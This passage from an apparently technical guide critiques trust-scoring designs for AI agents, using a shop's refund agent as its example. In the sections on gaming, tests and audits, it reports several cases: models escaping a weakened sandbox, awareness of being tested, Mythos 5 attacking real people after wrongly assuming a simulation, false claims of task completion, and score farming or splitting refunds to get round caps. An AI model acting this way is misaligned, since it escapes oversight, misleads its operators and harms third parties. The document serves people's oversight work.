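The weights produce a composite score for people to read, but Sato forbids using it as the only basis for an automatic change in authority. The system recommends more authority only when each of the five scores has reached its own threshold. This is sounder than using an average with a single threshold, provided the five scores measure what their names suggest.

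The self-assessment score compares the agent's confidence with the rules, not with the right decision. In the earlier example, 12 of the 50 refunds were wrong. If all 50 were within the rules and the agent declared 95% confidence each time, every refund would count as strong positive evidence, including the wrong ones.

The shop could compare confidence with verified outcomes instead. Rabanser and colleagues do this with the Brier score, which is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). The agent that always declares 95% would score 0.78. Declaring 76%, its true success rate, would raise its score to 0.82, the highest possible with a constant figure. The score therefore rewards an agent for stating its real chance of success.

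Some rules for the judgment score penalise the agent for what people do. If the agent flags a suspicious $400 claim at 7 p.m., after the manager has gone home, and the request times out, the rules record a strongly negative signal. They do so because Sato considers an urgent decision with no person available the riskiest outcome in the protocol. That may justify alerting the operator, but the agent did ask for help, and its score now partly reflects the shop's staffing. The timeout also triggers a recommendation to reduce the agent's authority and, for 30 days, blocks any recommendation to increase it.

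An agent's score falls if a manager approves its request in 25 seconds and rises if the manager takes 35. Sato added the time threshold to stop agents from escalating trivial decisions for easy credit, but a manager who knows the orders well may decide a serious case quickly. Failing to ask for help lowers the score only if the agent has declared that it was uncertain, so an agent that never declares uncertainty is not penalized for never escalating.

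The formula for precision is 1 − min(1, r/0.05), where r is the share of the agent's recorded changes that it later reversed. In Sato's example, an agent reverses one change out of 47, so r is 2.1% and precision should be 0.57, but the draft gives 0.90. Correcting this lowers the agent's composite score from 0.79 to 0.73. Three reversals out of 47 would reduce precision to zero, so a few reversals can heavily penalize an agent with a short record.

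This way of measuring precision also discourages correction. An agent loses precision if it cancels a wrong refund a minute after issuing it, but keeps a perfect score if it leaves the mistake in place. The shop could instead count wrong refunds in a checked sample and treat quick corrections as reducing the harm.

The adaptability measure has a similar loophole. If the agent gets around the cap by splitting a refused $80 refund in two, the log will contain a refusal followed by a successful new attempt, which could count as good adaptation under the rules.

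Sato derives all five scores from signed records that the agent cannot edit, which protects the scores from false self-reports. An agent could still inflate its scores by learning which genuine actions earn credit. Two operators could also compute different scores from the same log, because Sato describes most signals only as "positive" or "strongly negative", without numerical values.

### What an agent could do and what it has tried to do

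All the measurements so far concern how an agent behaves. *KYA* (Know Your Agents), an open-source system (Quadri, 2026), first scores what an agent could do, based on its tools, data and supervision. Every agent starts with 5 points of risk. Each tool that can change records adds 4, write access adds 6, and the riskiest applicable type of data adds as many as 60. An agent that works without human oversight gets another 30.

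Counting only these factors and 20 points for financial data, the shop's agent would score 35 ("medium" risk in KYA) if a person approved each refund and 65 ("high" risk) if nobody did. The agent makes the same decisions in both cases, so this static score measures how much damage it could do, not how reliable it is.

Some combinations of capabilities multiply the static score. If an agent can run code and also takes input from users, the multiplier is 1.5, because a hostile message might lead the agent to run hostile code. Multipliers can at most double the score, and the total is capped at 100. In a test on six agent definitions, the multipliers moved two into a higher risk band.

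A second score covers what the agent has tried to do. KYA counts attempts to use tools outside the agent's approved list, calls refused because the user lacked the right role, actions that policy blocked, attempts to reach another organisation's data, data leaks and other policy violations. By default it counts them over 24 hours and combines them as follows:

runtime score = min(50, Σ wₛ · log₂(1 + cₛ))

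Here cₛ is the number of events of type s and wₛ is the weight for that type. The logarithm makes each repetition count for less. Quadri intends one unapproved tool call plus one leak of personal data to look worse than ten unapproved tool calls. With equal weights, however, the call and the leak together score 2w, while ten calls score 3.46w. To get the intended order, the leak has to weigh at least about two and a half times as much as the tool call. A separate KYA score deducts 3 points for an unapproved call and 10 for a leak, and weights in that ratio would be enough.

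The formula uses counts, so ten blocked actions have the same effect whether the agent attempted 20 actions that day or 10,000. An idle agent scores zero. An operator who wants to compare agents would also need the number of attempts.

KYA adds the two scores into a total of up to 100, which loses much of the benefit of separating them. An agent with a static score of 65 and a clean record has the same total as one with a static score of 35 and 30 points for misconduct. The first agent needs supervision in proportion to the damage it could do, while the second needs someone to find out what it has been attempting. The shop should display the two scores side by side.

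On KYA's scale, a higher number means more risk, so a score of 82 would place an agent in the "high" risk band. The same score is "trusted" on AWS's scale.

None of these designs bases its weights on data about which agents later failed, so the second decimal place of a composite score means very little. Quadri does not claim that the default weights are optimal, Nag and colleagues have not yet calibrated theirs, and AWS offers its weights as a starting template.

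### Measuring reliability beyond the success rate

Two agents can both get 80% of claims right and still differ in a way that matters to the shop. One might fail on the same fifth of claims every time, so that staff can learn to take those over. The other might fail on any claim, depending on the run. To tell such agents apart, Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, and defined twelve measures in four groups:

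| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail; whether they use the same mix of actions; whether they take them in the same order; how much cost and time vary |
| Robustness | The share of normal accuracy that remains after tool faults, after changes in data formats, and after rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
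| Safety | The share of tasks without a violation, and how severe the violations are |

The consistency of outcomes on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, the value is 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three do. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so this measure is useful only alongside the success rate.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, and they treat it as a hard constraint that must not deteriorate. Their summary figure for safety has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, so an agent that does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99. They also report the rate and the severity separately,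 and an operator would need both figures to notice such an agent.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released the 15 models between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded the instructions in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail at random with 20% probability. Over the 24 months, reliability improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose much more.

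Outcome consistency was low in every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. They tended to choose similar actions across runs but in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can find more ways to solve a problem.

Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. Customers phrase the same complaint in many ways, so the shop should test rewordings too. It could take 30 past claims with known answers, write five versions of each and run them through a copy of the system.

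Newer models broke the customer service rules much less often. The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund. This is another reason to score the shop agent's refunds separately and give them their own floor.

These results come from two benchmarks, each run with one scaffold, and a language model judged the safety violations. They also predate the latest models. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, from November 2026, introduces a test of whether models answer 544 elementary questions, and slight variations of them, correctly every time. Google reports significant progress over the previous six months. Answering easy single questions is less demanding than a long exchange with a customer, so an operator still has to measure its own agent's consistency.

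### How much a clean record proves

Even a well-chosen measurement can rest on too few cases. Suppose the agent gets each refund wrong with a fixed probability p, independently of the others. The probability of n correct refunds in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong has a 12% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so 20 correct refunds do not prove that an agent's error rate is below 10%.

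The usual convention is to rule out only failure rates so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

3/n is a good approximation for more than about 20 cases. The last column below uses the same reasoning for a record with one failure.

| Cases checked | Upper bound with no failures | Upper bound with one failure |
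|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

Sato requires at least 20 sessions before the system may recommend more authority. After 20 sessions without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 13.9%, or about one session in seven. At that rate, if the shop's agent issued 200 refunds a month, about 28 would be wrong. Twenty sessions may be enough to let an agent draft more kinds of replies, but they are too few to let it make payments unsupervised.

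In the draft's example, the agent earns its recommendation after 30 sessions, 26 of which reached their goal. The upper bound on its rate of missed goals is about 28%. Its judgment score of 0.88 is based on three or four escalations, and even four correct ones would leave an upper bound of 53% on its error rate. The minimum should therefore apply to the events behind each score rather than to sessions, because an operator learns little about an agent's escalations from 30 sessions if most of them contained none.

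AWS's window of 50 actions has the same limitation. Even with no failures, it gives a bound of 5.8%. If only one action in 20 is a refund, the window will usually hold two or three refunds, and if none of three refunds fails, the bound for refunds is still 63%. The shop would do better with a separate window for each scope, such as the last 300 refunds that staff checked.

An operator can also use the formula to plan how many cases to check. The shop needs 299 checked refunds without an error to show that fewer than 1% are wrong, and 2,995 to show that fewer than 0.1% are. For the record described at the start, in which staff agreed with 412 of 420 refunds, the observed error rate is 1.9% and the upper bound is about 3.4%. The manager should compare the upper bound with the threshold for unsupervised refunds.

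These bounds assume that staff checked a random sample and recognised every mistake. They also assume that mistakes are independent, which is untrue if one faulty delivery feed causes 30 wrong refunds in an afternoon. Finally, they assume that the failure rate stayed the same, so cases handled by an earlier version of the agent, or before a new kind of fraud appeared, may not belong in n.

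## Keeping the score current and checking that it predicts behaviour

The shop's upper bound of 3.4% on wrong refunds holds for next month only if the agent, its tools and its customers stay much the same. They rarely do, so the operator has to decide how quickly to discount old evidence. The operator also has to check from time to time that high-scoring agents still fail rarely.

### Windows and forgetting factors

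A rolling window counts only the most recent results. Suppose staff check every refund and the window holds the last 300. If the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, the window will show about 6% after 150 more refunds and 10% only after 300. AWS's window of 50 actions would reflect the change six times as fast, but a rate estimated from 50 results has a wide margin of error. The shop could keep two windows, a short one to raise an alarm and a long one to estimate the rate.

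Windows also forget abruptly. A refund to a stranger's card counts in full while it is the 300th most recent result, then vanishes from the score when the next result comes in. A forgetting factor avoids this by reducing the weight of every earlier result a little each time. Microsoft's *Advanced Trust & Behavior Monitoring*, a tutorial for software that manages groups of agents, describes measures that work like this, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

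new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × latest result

The latest 22 results carry about 90% of the weight in the score. For an agent with a steady success rate, the score fluctuates about as much as a plain average of 19 results. A single failure lowers it from 0.95 to 0.86. The score is sensitive enough to catch a sudden decline, but too noisy to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one.

A forgetting factor can also act on counts. Schachter's *Earned Autonomy* describes a home-made system for office agents that counts successes (α) and failures (β) for each agent and type of task. Both counts start at 1. Trust is α/(α + β), and uncertainty is 2/(α + β). If a score has had no update for a week, the system multiplies both counts by 0.95 every day, but never lets either fall below 1.

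With counts of 85 and 8, trust is 0.91 and uncertainty is 0.02. After 30 days, the counts have shrunk to about 18.2 and 1.7, so trust is still 0.91 but uncertainty has risen to 0.10. On day 38, uncertainty passes 0.15, Schachter's limit for letting an agent act immediately. A manager can see that the agent did well but the evidence is getting old, which they couldn't tell from a lower score alone.

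The rule skips scores in regular use, so it does little about an agent that gets worse while it is busy. Schachter credits the forgetting factor with catching a decline in one agent's emails within two weeks of a model update. But the rule would have applied only if people reviewed those emails less than once a week. Otherwise, the drop probably came from rejections, which add 2 to β. Four rejections in a row bring trust below 0.85 when the counts are 85 and 8, but it takes 85 rejections when they are 1,000 and 8. Shrinking all the counts on a schedule, including those in use, would keep a long record from hiding a recent decline.

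### Decay while an agent is idle

Decay moves a score back toward a neutral value, the baseline, when no new evidence arrives. If the score is s, the baseline is b and the half-life is H days, the score after t days is:

b + (s − b)·2^(−t/H)

The gap between the score and the baseline halves every half-life. With a baseline of 0.50 and a half-life of 30 days, a score of 0.90 falls to 0.70 after 30 days and 0.60 after 60.

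Sato sets default half-lives of 60 days for self-assessment, 45 for judgment and adaptability, and 30 for effectiveness and precision. The requirement is looser than the formula, since it is only that at least half the gap be gone after one half-life. In Sato's example, effectiveness falls from 0.87 to 0.685 after 45 idle days, while the formula gives 0.63. Both values comply, so two operators with the same evidence and the same half-life can report different scores.

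The draft also contradicts itself about bad scores. One rule forbids a score to rise without new evidence, but another makes a score below the baseline drift up to it. With a 30-day half-life, the second rule would raise an idle agent's score from 0.20 to 0.35 after a month and 0.43 after two. This can be defended if the score represents what the operator knows, because an old bad record, like an old good one, is less informative than a recent one. But if the model, prompt or tools caused the failures, they will not have improved while the agent was idle.

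Schachter's system has a similar gap. It bars an agent from proposing actions while its trust is below 0.60 and its uncertainty is below 0.40. This rule bars an agent with counts of 3 and 12. Because the agent can no longer propose anything, its counts shrink, and after about four weeks its uncertainty passes 0.40 and the bar lapses. The risk is modest because the agent can then only write drafts for approval. A safer rule would still let uncertainty grow with time, but would lift a restriction only after new evidence, such as a set of supervised refunds.

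Default rates of decay differ enormously. Suppose the shop's agent stops at 6 p.m. on Friday and resumes at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. Nomotic's *Dynamic Trust*, which documents a system for governing agents, sets a default loss of 0.01 an hour. The table compares the designs for an agent that had 0.80 on Friday:

| Design | Default rule for idle time | Score on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Schachter | No change in the first week | 0.80 |
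| Sato, 30-day half-life | Half the gap to 0.50 every 30 days | 0.78 |
| Microsoft | 2 points an hour on a scale of 0 to 1,000 | 0.67 |
| Nomotic | 0.01 an hour toward 0.50 | 0.50 |

Under Nomotic's default, the agent would start every week with the score of an unknown agent and need 30 successes in a row to get back to 0.80. Under Microsoft's, it would drop from the "trusted" tier to "standard" every weekend. A shop has no reason to think its agent gets worse at reading delivery dates over a weekend, so it should change both defaults.

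Decay can also take a score below the neutral point. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes SkillFortify, a tool for vetting skills, which are packages of instructions or code that agents load. In the paper's simulation, an abandoned skill's score falls from 0.85 to 0.35 after 90 days and to 0.14 after 180. That is defensible for software, because nobody is fixing newly discovered flaws in an abandoned skill, but an agent's inactivity is not a comparable warning sign. On a scale where 0.50 means "don't know", letting an idle agent's score decay to 0.14 would treat a lack of evidence as evidence of misconduct.

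### How old a score may be

A system that receives a score from elsewhere also needs to know when the issuer computed it. Hood recommends these maximum ages:

| Action | Maximum age of the score |
|---|---|
| Read-only queries | 24 hours |
| Execution without an external effect | 1 hour |
| Execution with an external effect, such as changing a record | 5 minutes |
| Delegation with elevated authority | 1 minute |
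| Purchases and other payments | 30 seconds |

Short limits make sense for payments, because an agent caught misbehaving a minute ago could otherwise keep making payments under its old score. The limits are recommendations, and anyone using the scores may choose others but must document them.

Hood suggests that issuers refresh the scores of agents that handle transactions at least every five minutes, but the strictest limit requires a score less than 30 seconds old. If an issuer refreshes exactly every five minutes, only one in ten payments, on average, will occur while the score is that recent. The system would have to refuse the other nine or request a new score for each.

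The limits also apply only to how long ago the score was computed, not to the age of the evidence. A score computed ten seconds ago passes the test for payments even if it is based on refunds that staff checked last spring. The shop therefore needs both the date of the computation and the date of the most recent checked refund.

### Penalties larger than rewards

Many designers make a score fall faster than it rises. Nomotic adds 0.01 for a successful action and deducts 0.05 for a violation, so one violation cancels five successes. The stated aim is to prevent "trust farming", in which an agent performs many low-risk actions quickly to earn trust for one high-risk action.

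If a share v of the agent's actions are violations, the average change per action is:

0.01(1 − v) − 0.05v = 0.01 − 0.06v

This is positive whenever v is below one in six (16.7%). An agent that breaks a rule in 10% of its actions gains 0.004 per action on average, and would climb from 0.50 to near the maximum in about 125 actions. An agent with a 1% violation rate reaches the same level sooner. Nobody chose the 16.7% threshold, but over a long record the score mostly indicates whether an agent's violation rate is above or below it.

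In general, with a reward r and a penalty p, the score rises when violations are rarer than r/(r + p). Nomotic justifies its ratio of penalty to reward by arguing that one serious violation can do more harm than 50 successes prevent. Taken literally, that argument requires a penalty at least 50 times the reward, which would put the break-even violation rate at about 2% or lower. A 1% limit would require a penalty 99 times the reward, and a single violation would then wipe out almost any score.

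The penalty does little to prevent farming either, because an agent that commits no violations while it builds its record never incurs it. A new agent can go from 0.50 to 0.80 with 30 order lookups, which take perhaps a minute. Wrong refunds that stay within the rules can also earn the reward, just as they can raise Sato's self-assessment score, unless a person notices and revokes the approvals.

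Schachter counts each rejection twice but calculates trust as a ratio of the counts, which works better. If people reject a share f of an agent's proposals, its trust settles near (1 − f)/(1 + f). A 10% rejection rate gives 0.82, and the threshold of 0.85 for acting immediately corresponds to a rejection rate of about 8%. The score still depends on how often the agent fails, but it is lower than the success rate it resembles. It would be clearer to report the actual success rate and set the threshold according to how much harm a failure would do.

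Microsoft's tutorial has the opposite asymmetry. A successful task raises both policy compliance and output quality, while a failed task lowers only output quality. The tutorial explains that an agent can fail a task and still follow policy. But an agent can also complete a task while breaking policy, so success is poor evidence of compliance, and only a check against the policy should change the compliance measure.

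### What to keep when the agent changes

A new version of a model can behave very differently from the last. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from more than 1,800 scenarios that Anthropic ran in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain the agent. An agent could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The scenarios gave the agent a much stronger incentive to escape than ordinary work would. Even so, a trust score based on Mythos 5's behaviour would be badly out of date for Mythos 5.2, and a later version could behave worse.

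When the shop replaces its model, it should keep the old records but file them under the old version. The definition of a correct refund, the thresholds and the floors can stay the same, since they depend on the shop's work and the cost of mistakes. Records of past failures are especially worth keeping, because the shop can use each one to test the new version.

The count of successes should start again when a new version of the agent replaces the old one. If the old version got 412 of 420 refunds right and the new one gets 44 of its first 50, pooling them gives 97%, which hides the decline. The earlier formula for borrowing from a broader record, with the old rate weighted as 10 cases, gives (9.8 + 44)/60, or 90%, which is close to the new version's 88%. Schachter's system raises the agent's uncertainty when the underlying model changes, which has a similar effect.

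The shop could shorten the wait by running the new version on 300 past claims in a copy of its systems. If the new version decides all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate for such claims is 1%. This test can't show how customers would have answered the new version's messages, so staff still need to check live refunds at first.

AWS makes such tests a condition of release. Every change to the prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a run against cases with known answers, including some hostile ones. A single unauthorised tool call in a hostile case blocks the new version. If safety later falls below the minimum, the system restores the last version that passed. An operator who keeps separate records for each version can restore the matching score too. A provider may also update a hosted model even when the operator changes nothing, so the operator should lock the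 model version where possible and otherwise repeat the tests on a schedule.

Monitoring can detect some unannounced changes. Microsoft's software compares the agent's recent mix of actions with its past mix using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and raises an alert above 0.5. At the shop, this threshold would miss some large changes. If refunds rose from 5% to 20% of the agent's actions, the divergence would be only 0.14 (with natural logarithms), and refunds would have to reach about 38% to trigger an alert.

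Nomotic deducts up to 0.04 from the score at each check while the agent's behaviour departs from its usual pattern. But an agent may issue more refunds in January just because customers are returning presents. An unusual pattern is a good reason to review more of the refunds, and the score can then be adjusted based on the results.

### Gaming the record

An agent, or whoever controls it, can gain from a score that does not match its behaviour. The simplest way to get such a score is to complete easy tasks, though this helps less when each score covers a narrow scope. Sato recommends separate records for different types of work, partly because a good score may not carry over to a new setting.

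A harder case is an agent that behaves well until the stakes are high enough. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an agent in a market where a good reputation attracts business. At any moment it can go on working honestly or take some of the value that customers have entrusted to it, lose its reputation and start again. In simplified form, cheating pays when:

gain from cheating > (future income if honest − future income after restarting) + cost of restarting

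Suppose an outside firm's agent can expect $5,000 in future income if it stays honest, or $4,000, minus a $200 restart cost, if it cheats and restarts. Cheating then pays if the agent can take more than $1,200. A better reputation raises the income the agent would lose by cheating, but it also brings in more money to take, so it can make cheating more tempting.

A deposit that the agent forfeits for misconduct increases what it stands to lose by misbehaving. However, Gatta and colleagues note that a deposit also makes honest work more expensive and can change how much effort the agent puts into quality. The operator can instead limit what the agent could gain by misbehaving. *AgentValve* (2026), a proposal for authorising payments between agents, warns that a buyer who turns a global reputation score directly into a payment decision can put an unlimited amount at risk. If the shop caps refunds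 at $50 per order and $1,000 per day, whatever the agent's score, it can lose at most $1,000 a day to improper refunds.

The model assumes an agent that acts for profit, which fits an outside supplier better than the shop's own agent. But customers can use the shop's agent to carry out the same strategy, by making small honest claims until they learn what it accepts and then making a large false one.

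An agent with a bad record can benefit from starting again under a new identity whenever newcomers get a better score than known offenders. Under Sato's scheme, a new identity resets the record, so an agent at 0.20 would rise to 0.50 by re-registering. Sato therefore advises tying records to a stable identity. An operator should also give newcomers few permissions, so that returning to a neutral score gains an agent little. Sato also requires sessions cut short by revocation to count, because an agent could otherwise provoke a revocation to escape a bad mark.

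Cheap identities also make it easy to fake reviews. Xiong and colleagues found that the median cost of fabricating or destroying an agent's reputation was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as part of apparently coordinated groups. According to *AgentValve*, the flags are based on which accounts received their first funds from the same source, which suggests coordination without proving it. If the flags are right, few of the scores are meaningful, since removing the flagged reviews leaves 86.8% of the rated agents on Base with no reviews.

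### Agents that notice tests

Known-answer tests predict real conduct only if the agent treats them like real work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Mythos 5.2, the version with the low rate of sandbox violations, says it suspects this more often than earlier Claude models did. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic believes this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

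Anthropic also looked in the models' internal states for suspicion that they were being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The 43% doesn't measure how much better the model behaves when it suspects a test, and cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the effect.

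Suspicion that a situation is simulated can also make a model's conduct worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

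Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A trust score should therefore count a failed test in full, but give a passed test less weight until the operator has compared test results with real work. If the shop's agent handles 98% of planted claims correctly but only 88% of real ones of similar difficulty, the planted claims are a poor predictor of its real work, whether because the agent recognises them or because they are too simple.

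### When trusted agents are checked less

A good score usually leads people to check an agent less, which can raise its score further. Suppose the shop's agent issues 1,000 refunds, 100 of them wrong. Staff review a random 10% and find 10 mistakes. If the system counts the 900 unreviewed refunds as successes, it records 10 failures in 1,000, so a true failure rate of 10% appears as 1%. If the manager sees that low rate and cuts reviews to 5%, the apparent rate falls to 0.5%, even though the true rate is still 10%.

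The correct estimate of the failure rate uses only the reviewed refunds. Of those 100 refunds, 10 were failures, which gives a rate of 10% with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 18%. Reviewing fewer refunds should widen this interval but not change the estimate on average.

Automatic scoring makes the mistake easy to make. The sample code in Microsoft's tutorial counts a completed tool call as a successful task without checking the result. Relying on an agent's own report that it has finished is no safer. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) examined five agent configurations on 108 benchmark tasks and confirmed false claims of completion in every model. Every model also had runs that passed with no traceable computation behind the answer.

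Approvals can also be misleading. Schachter found that agents were earning the right to act alone from approved drafts that people had largely rewritten. The system now measures how much of the text the person changed. An unedited draft adds 1 to the successes, one with up to 15% changed adds 0.7, and one with more than 70% changed adds 0.5 to the failures. Schachter considers this the most useful feature of the system. This measure would still miss a short but serious correction, such as changing a promised refund from $400 to $40, so the shop should count changes to amounts and names separately.

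Using other agents as reviewers does not break the loop in which a good record leads to fewer checks. In the experiments in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), more capable models checked a teammate with a good record roughly 60–85% less than the same models did without memory of that record. Less capable models barely adjusted. Agents that verified everything hesitated longer and were more likely to fail through indecision. The operator should therefore set the rate of review rather than leave it to the reviewer.

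Random audits provide evidence that does not depend on the score. The system selects refunds at random after the agent has issued them, so the agent cannot predict which ones staff will check. The auditor should not see the score, which might influence the verdict. Mistakes found through complaints belong in a separate count.

Some refunds may deserve more audits than others, and the estimated error rate then has to be weighted to account for the different audit rates. Suppose staff audit 5% of 800 small refunds and find 2 mistakes in 40, and audit 20% of 200 larger ones and find 4 in 40. Each mistake found in a small refund represents 20 mistakes, and each one found in a larger refund represents 5, so the estimate is 40 + 20 = 60 mistakes in 1,000 refunds, or 6%. Dividing the 6 mistakes by the 80 audits would give 7.5%.

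A percentage alone is a poor audit target because it can leave too few cases to reveal a problem. Auditing 10% of 200 refunds a month gives 20 cases. If the failure rate rises to 10%, 20 audits have an 88% chance of including at least one failure, but five audits have only a 41% chance. At 20 audits a month, it would take 15 months to collect the 299 clean checks needed to show an error rate below 1%. The shop might instead set a minimum of 60 audits a month for as long as the agent can pay out money, however high its score.

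### Comparing the score with later failures

Operators can also use audits to test the score. The system records the score with each action, and the operator later groups the audited actions into score bands and counts the failures in each. The recorded score must use only evidence from before the action, or it will seem to predict failures that it already includes. A shop with one agent will need many months of data, or results from other shops, to have enough audited actions in several bands.

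The results might look like this (the figures are illustrative):

| Score when the agent acted | Refunds audited | Wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90–1.00 | 400 | 24 | 6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 200 | 30 | 15% |

Here a score below 0.80 is a warning. Above that, a higher score makes no difference, since chance could easily explain the gap between error rates of 5% and 6%. A rule that let agents issue refunds alone only above 0.90 would hold back agents scoring between 0.80 and 0.90, which do just as well. The scores also aren't success rates, since agents in the middle band average about 0.85 but get 95% of refunds right.

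Permissions can distort this comparison. If agents with low scores work only under supervision, staff will block many of their bad refunds, and the lowest band may look the safest. The operator should therefore count what the agent proposed as well as what it carried out. Low-scoring agents may also receive easier claims, so the comparison should cover similar claims in each band.

Bands mean little if the score moves between them at random. When Sediqin and colleagues ran the same tasks five times, between 18% and 46% of tasks, depending on the agent, received scores in more than one band. Those scores were for single tasks, and a score based on hundreds of refunds should be steadier. The operator can check this by comparing scores computed from two random halves of the same month's audits.

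The operator can use the same records to choose the half-life, by recomputing past scores with half-lives of 15, 30 and 60 days and with no decay, then checking which version best predicts the next month's audited failures. A much simpler score is also worth testing, the share of the last 300 audited refunds that were right. If it predicts failures as well as the composite score does, the shop can stop computing the composite.

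## What a readable trust signal has to say

A score may predict failures well and still be of little use to a manager who cannot tell what it means for the refund on the screen. The manager needs a trust signal that is legible. A signal can be a score, a warning or a count of failures, and it is legible if its intended reader can answer five questions after reading it:

- What may the agent do?
- How often has it failed at that?
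- How recent is the evidence?
- What has changed?
- What should the reader do now?

Someone who sees only "Trust: 0.87" cannot answer any of these questions. The number is a composite score, not a success rate, but a manager might mistake it for one and think that it answers the second question.

To run the test, the shop can show the signal to about ten people who will have to use it, ask them the five questions, and compare their answers with the record. If several people get the same question wrong, that part of the signal needs rewriting. Asking readers whether they understand the signal is no substitute. In a survey described by RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, 63% of 463 respondents said they knew or thought they knew what the padlock icon in the Chrome browser meant, but only 7% gave the correct meaning. The five-question test measures only comprehension, since a reader can answer every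 question correctly and then ignore the signal.

### Four readers with different decisions

The people who read about an agent's reliability are not all deciding the same thing, so one display will rarely suit them all:

| Reader | Decision | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Approver in a hurry | Whether to allow this one action | Why the agent is asking, what the checks found, and what nobody can undo |
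| Operator | Whether the agent should keep its permissions | Failures in each scope, with counts, and changes since the last review |
| Auditor | Whether the operator's figures are right | The underlying records, how staff chose the cases, and the scoring method |
| Affected customer | Whether to accept the result or contest it | The decision, the reason for it, and how to reach a person |

Approvers need different information for different kinds of approval. AWS's security guidance page *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* distinguishes between judging a recommendation and deciding whether to allow a risky action. Low confidence is a useful warning about a recommendation, but it helps less with a risky action because an agent with doubts would not have asked to take it. For risky actions, AWS recommends checks that do not depend on the agent, such as whether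 the request departs from the agent's usual behaviour or looks like the result of manipulation.

The distinction is less sharp than the guidance implies, since an agent presumably also rates its own recommendations as right. The advice on wording applies to both. AWS warns that reviewers over-trust high confidence scores that come without an explanation. It suggests replacing the bare number with a sentence, such as one saying that the source material does not support the agent's answer well and the reviewer should verify it. It also suggests showing similar past decisions. For a $400 refund, the manager could see how staff decided the last five claims of that size.

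An auditor's records are a poor substitute for a trust signal that users can read. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a holding deposit on a flat and then deals with the letting agency's own agent. When that agent demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification, a security monitor stops the process. The log shows a correct refusal, but the user has lost the deposit and sees only a generic error message. A person handling the application could have negotiated, or decided that keeping the deposit was worth the loss of privacy.

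Bhatia and Neuman would give the user a short summary, separate from the log, of what the agents have completed and undone, what is still pending and what is irreversible. If stopping would cause an irreversible loss, the user should see the summary first and choose which loss to accept. For the shop, the summary might show that the agent has cancelled the replacement order, has not yet issued a return label, and has sent a $40 refund that the shop may be unable to recover.

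A customer rarely needs the agent's record. If the agent refused their claim, they want to know why, for example that the courier recorded delivery on 3 March, a day before the deadline, and whom to contact if that is wrong.

### The Progressive Trust summary for approvers

In the Progressive Trust draft, Sato requires the system to include a summary for the approver whenever an agent hands a decision to a person, and to compute it at that moment. A non-technical reader who is short of time must be able to understand it. The summary does not bind the approver, who may approve despite low scores or stop the agent despite high ones. Only that approver and auditors may see it.

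In Sato's worked example, the agent's composite score is 0.87 after 30 sessions, so the example shows what a designer could put beside that number.

The summary begins with the time the scores were computed, the number of sessions and the length of the measurement period. It then gives counts for some of the five scores. For effectiveness, for example, it shows that 26 sessions reached their goal and 4 did not. These counts are more useful than a score of 0.87 because the reader can see what the system counted and how much evidence there is. For precision, the summary gives only a rate, and a 2% reversal rate could mean one reversal in 50 changes or 20 in 1,000.

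Each score also has a trend ("improving", "stable" or "declining"), which by default covers the last ten sessions. Ten sessions are too few to identify a trend reliably, because an agent that steadily reaches its goal 87% of the time will miss it in three or more of ten sessions about 13% of the time by chance. The draft does not specify how large a drop counts as a decline. The summary also has no field for the agent version, so an approver who sees "declining" cannot tell whether the decline began with a new model.

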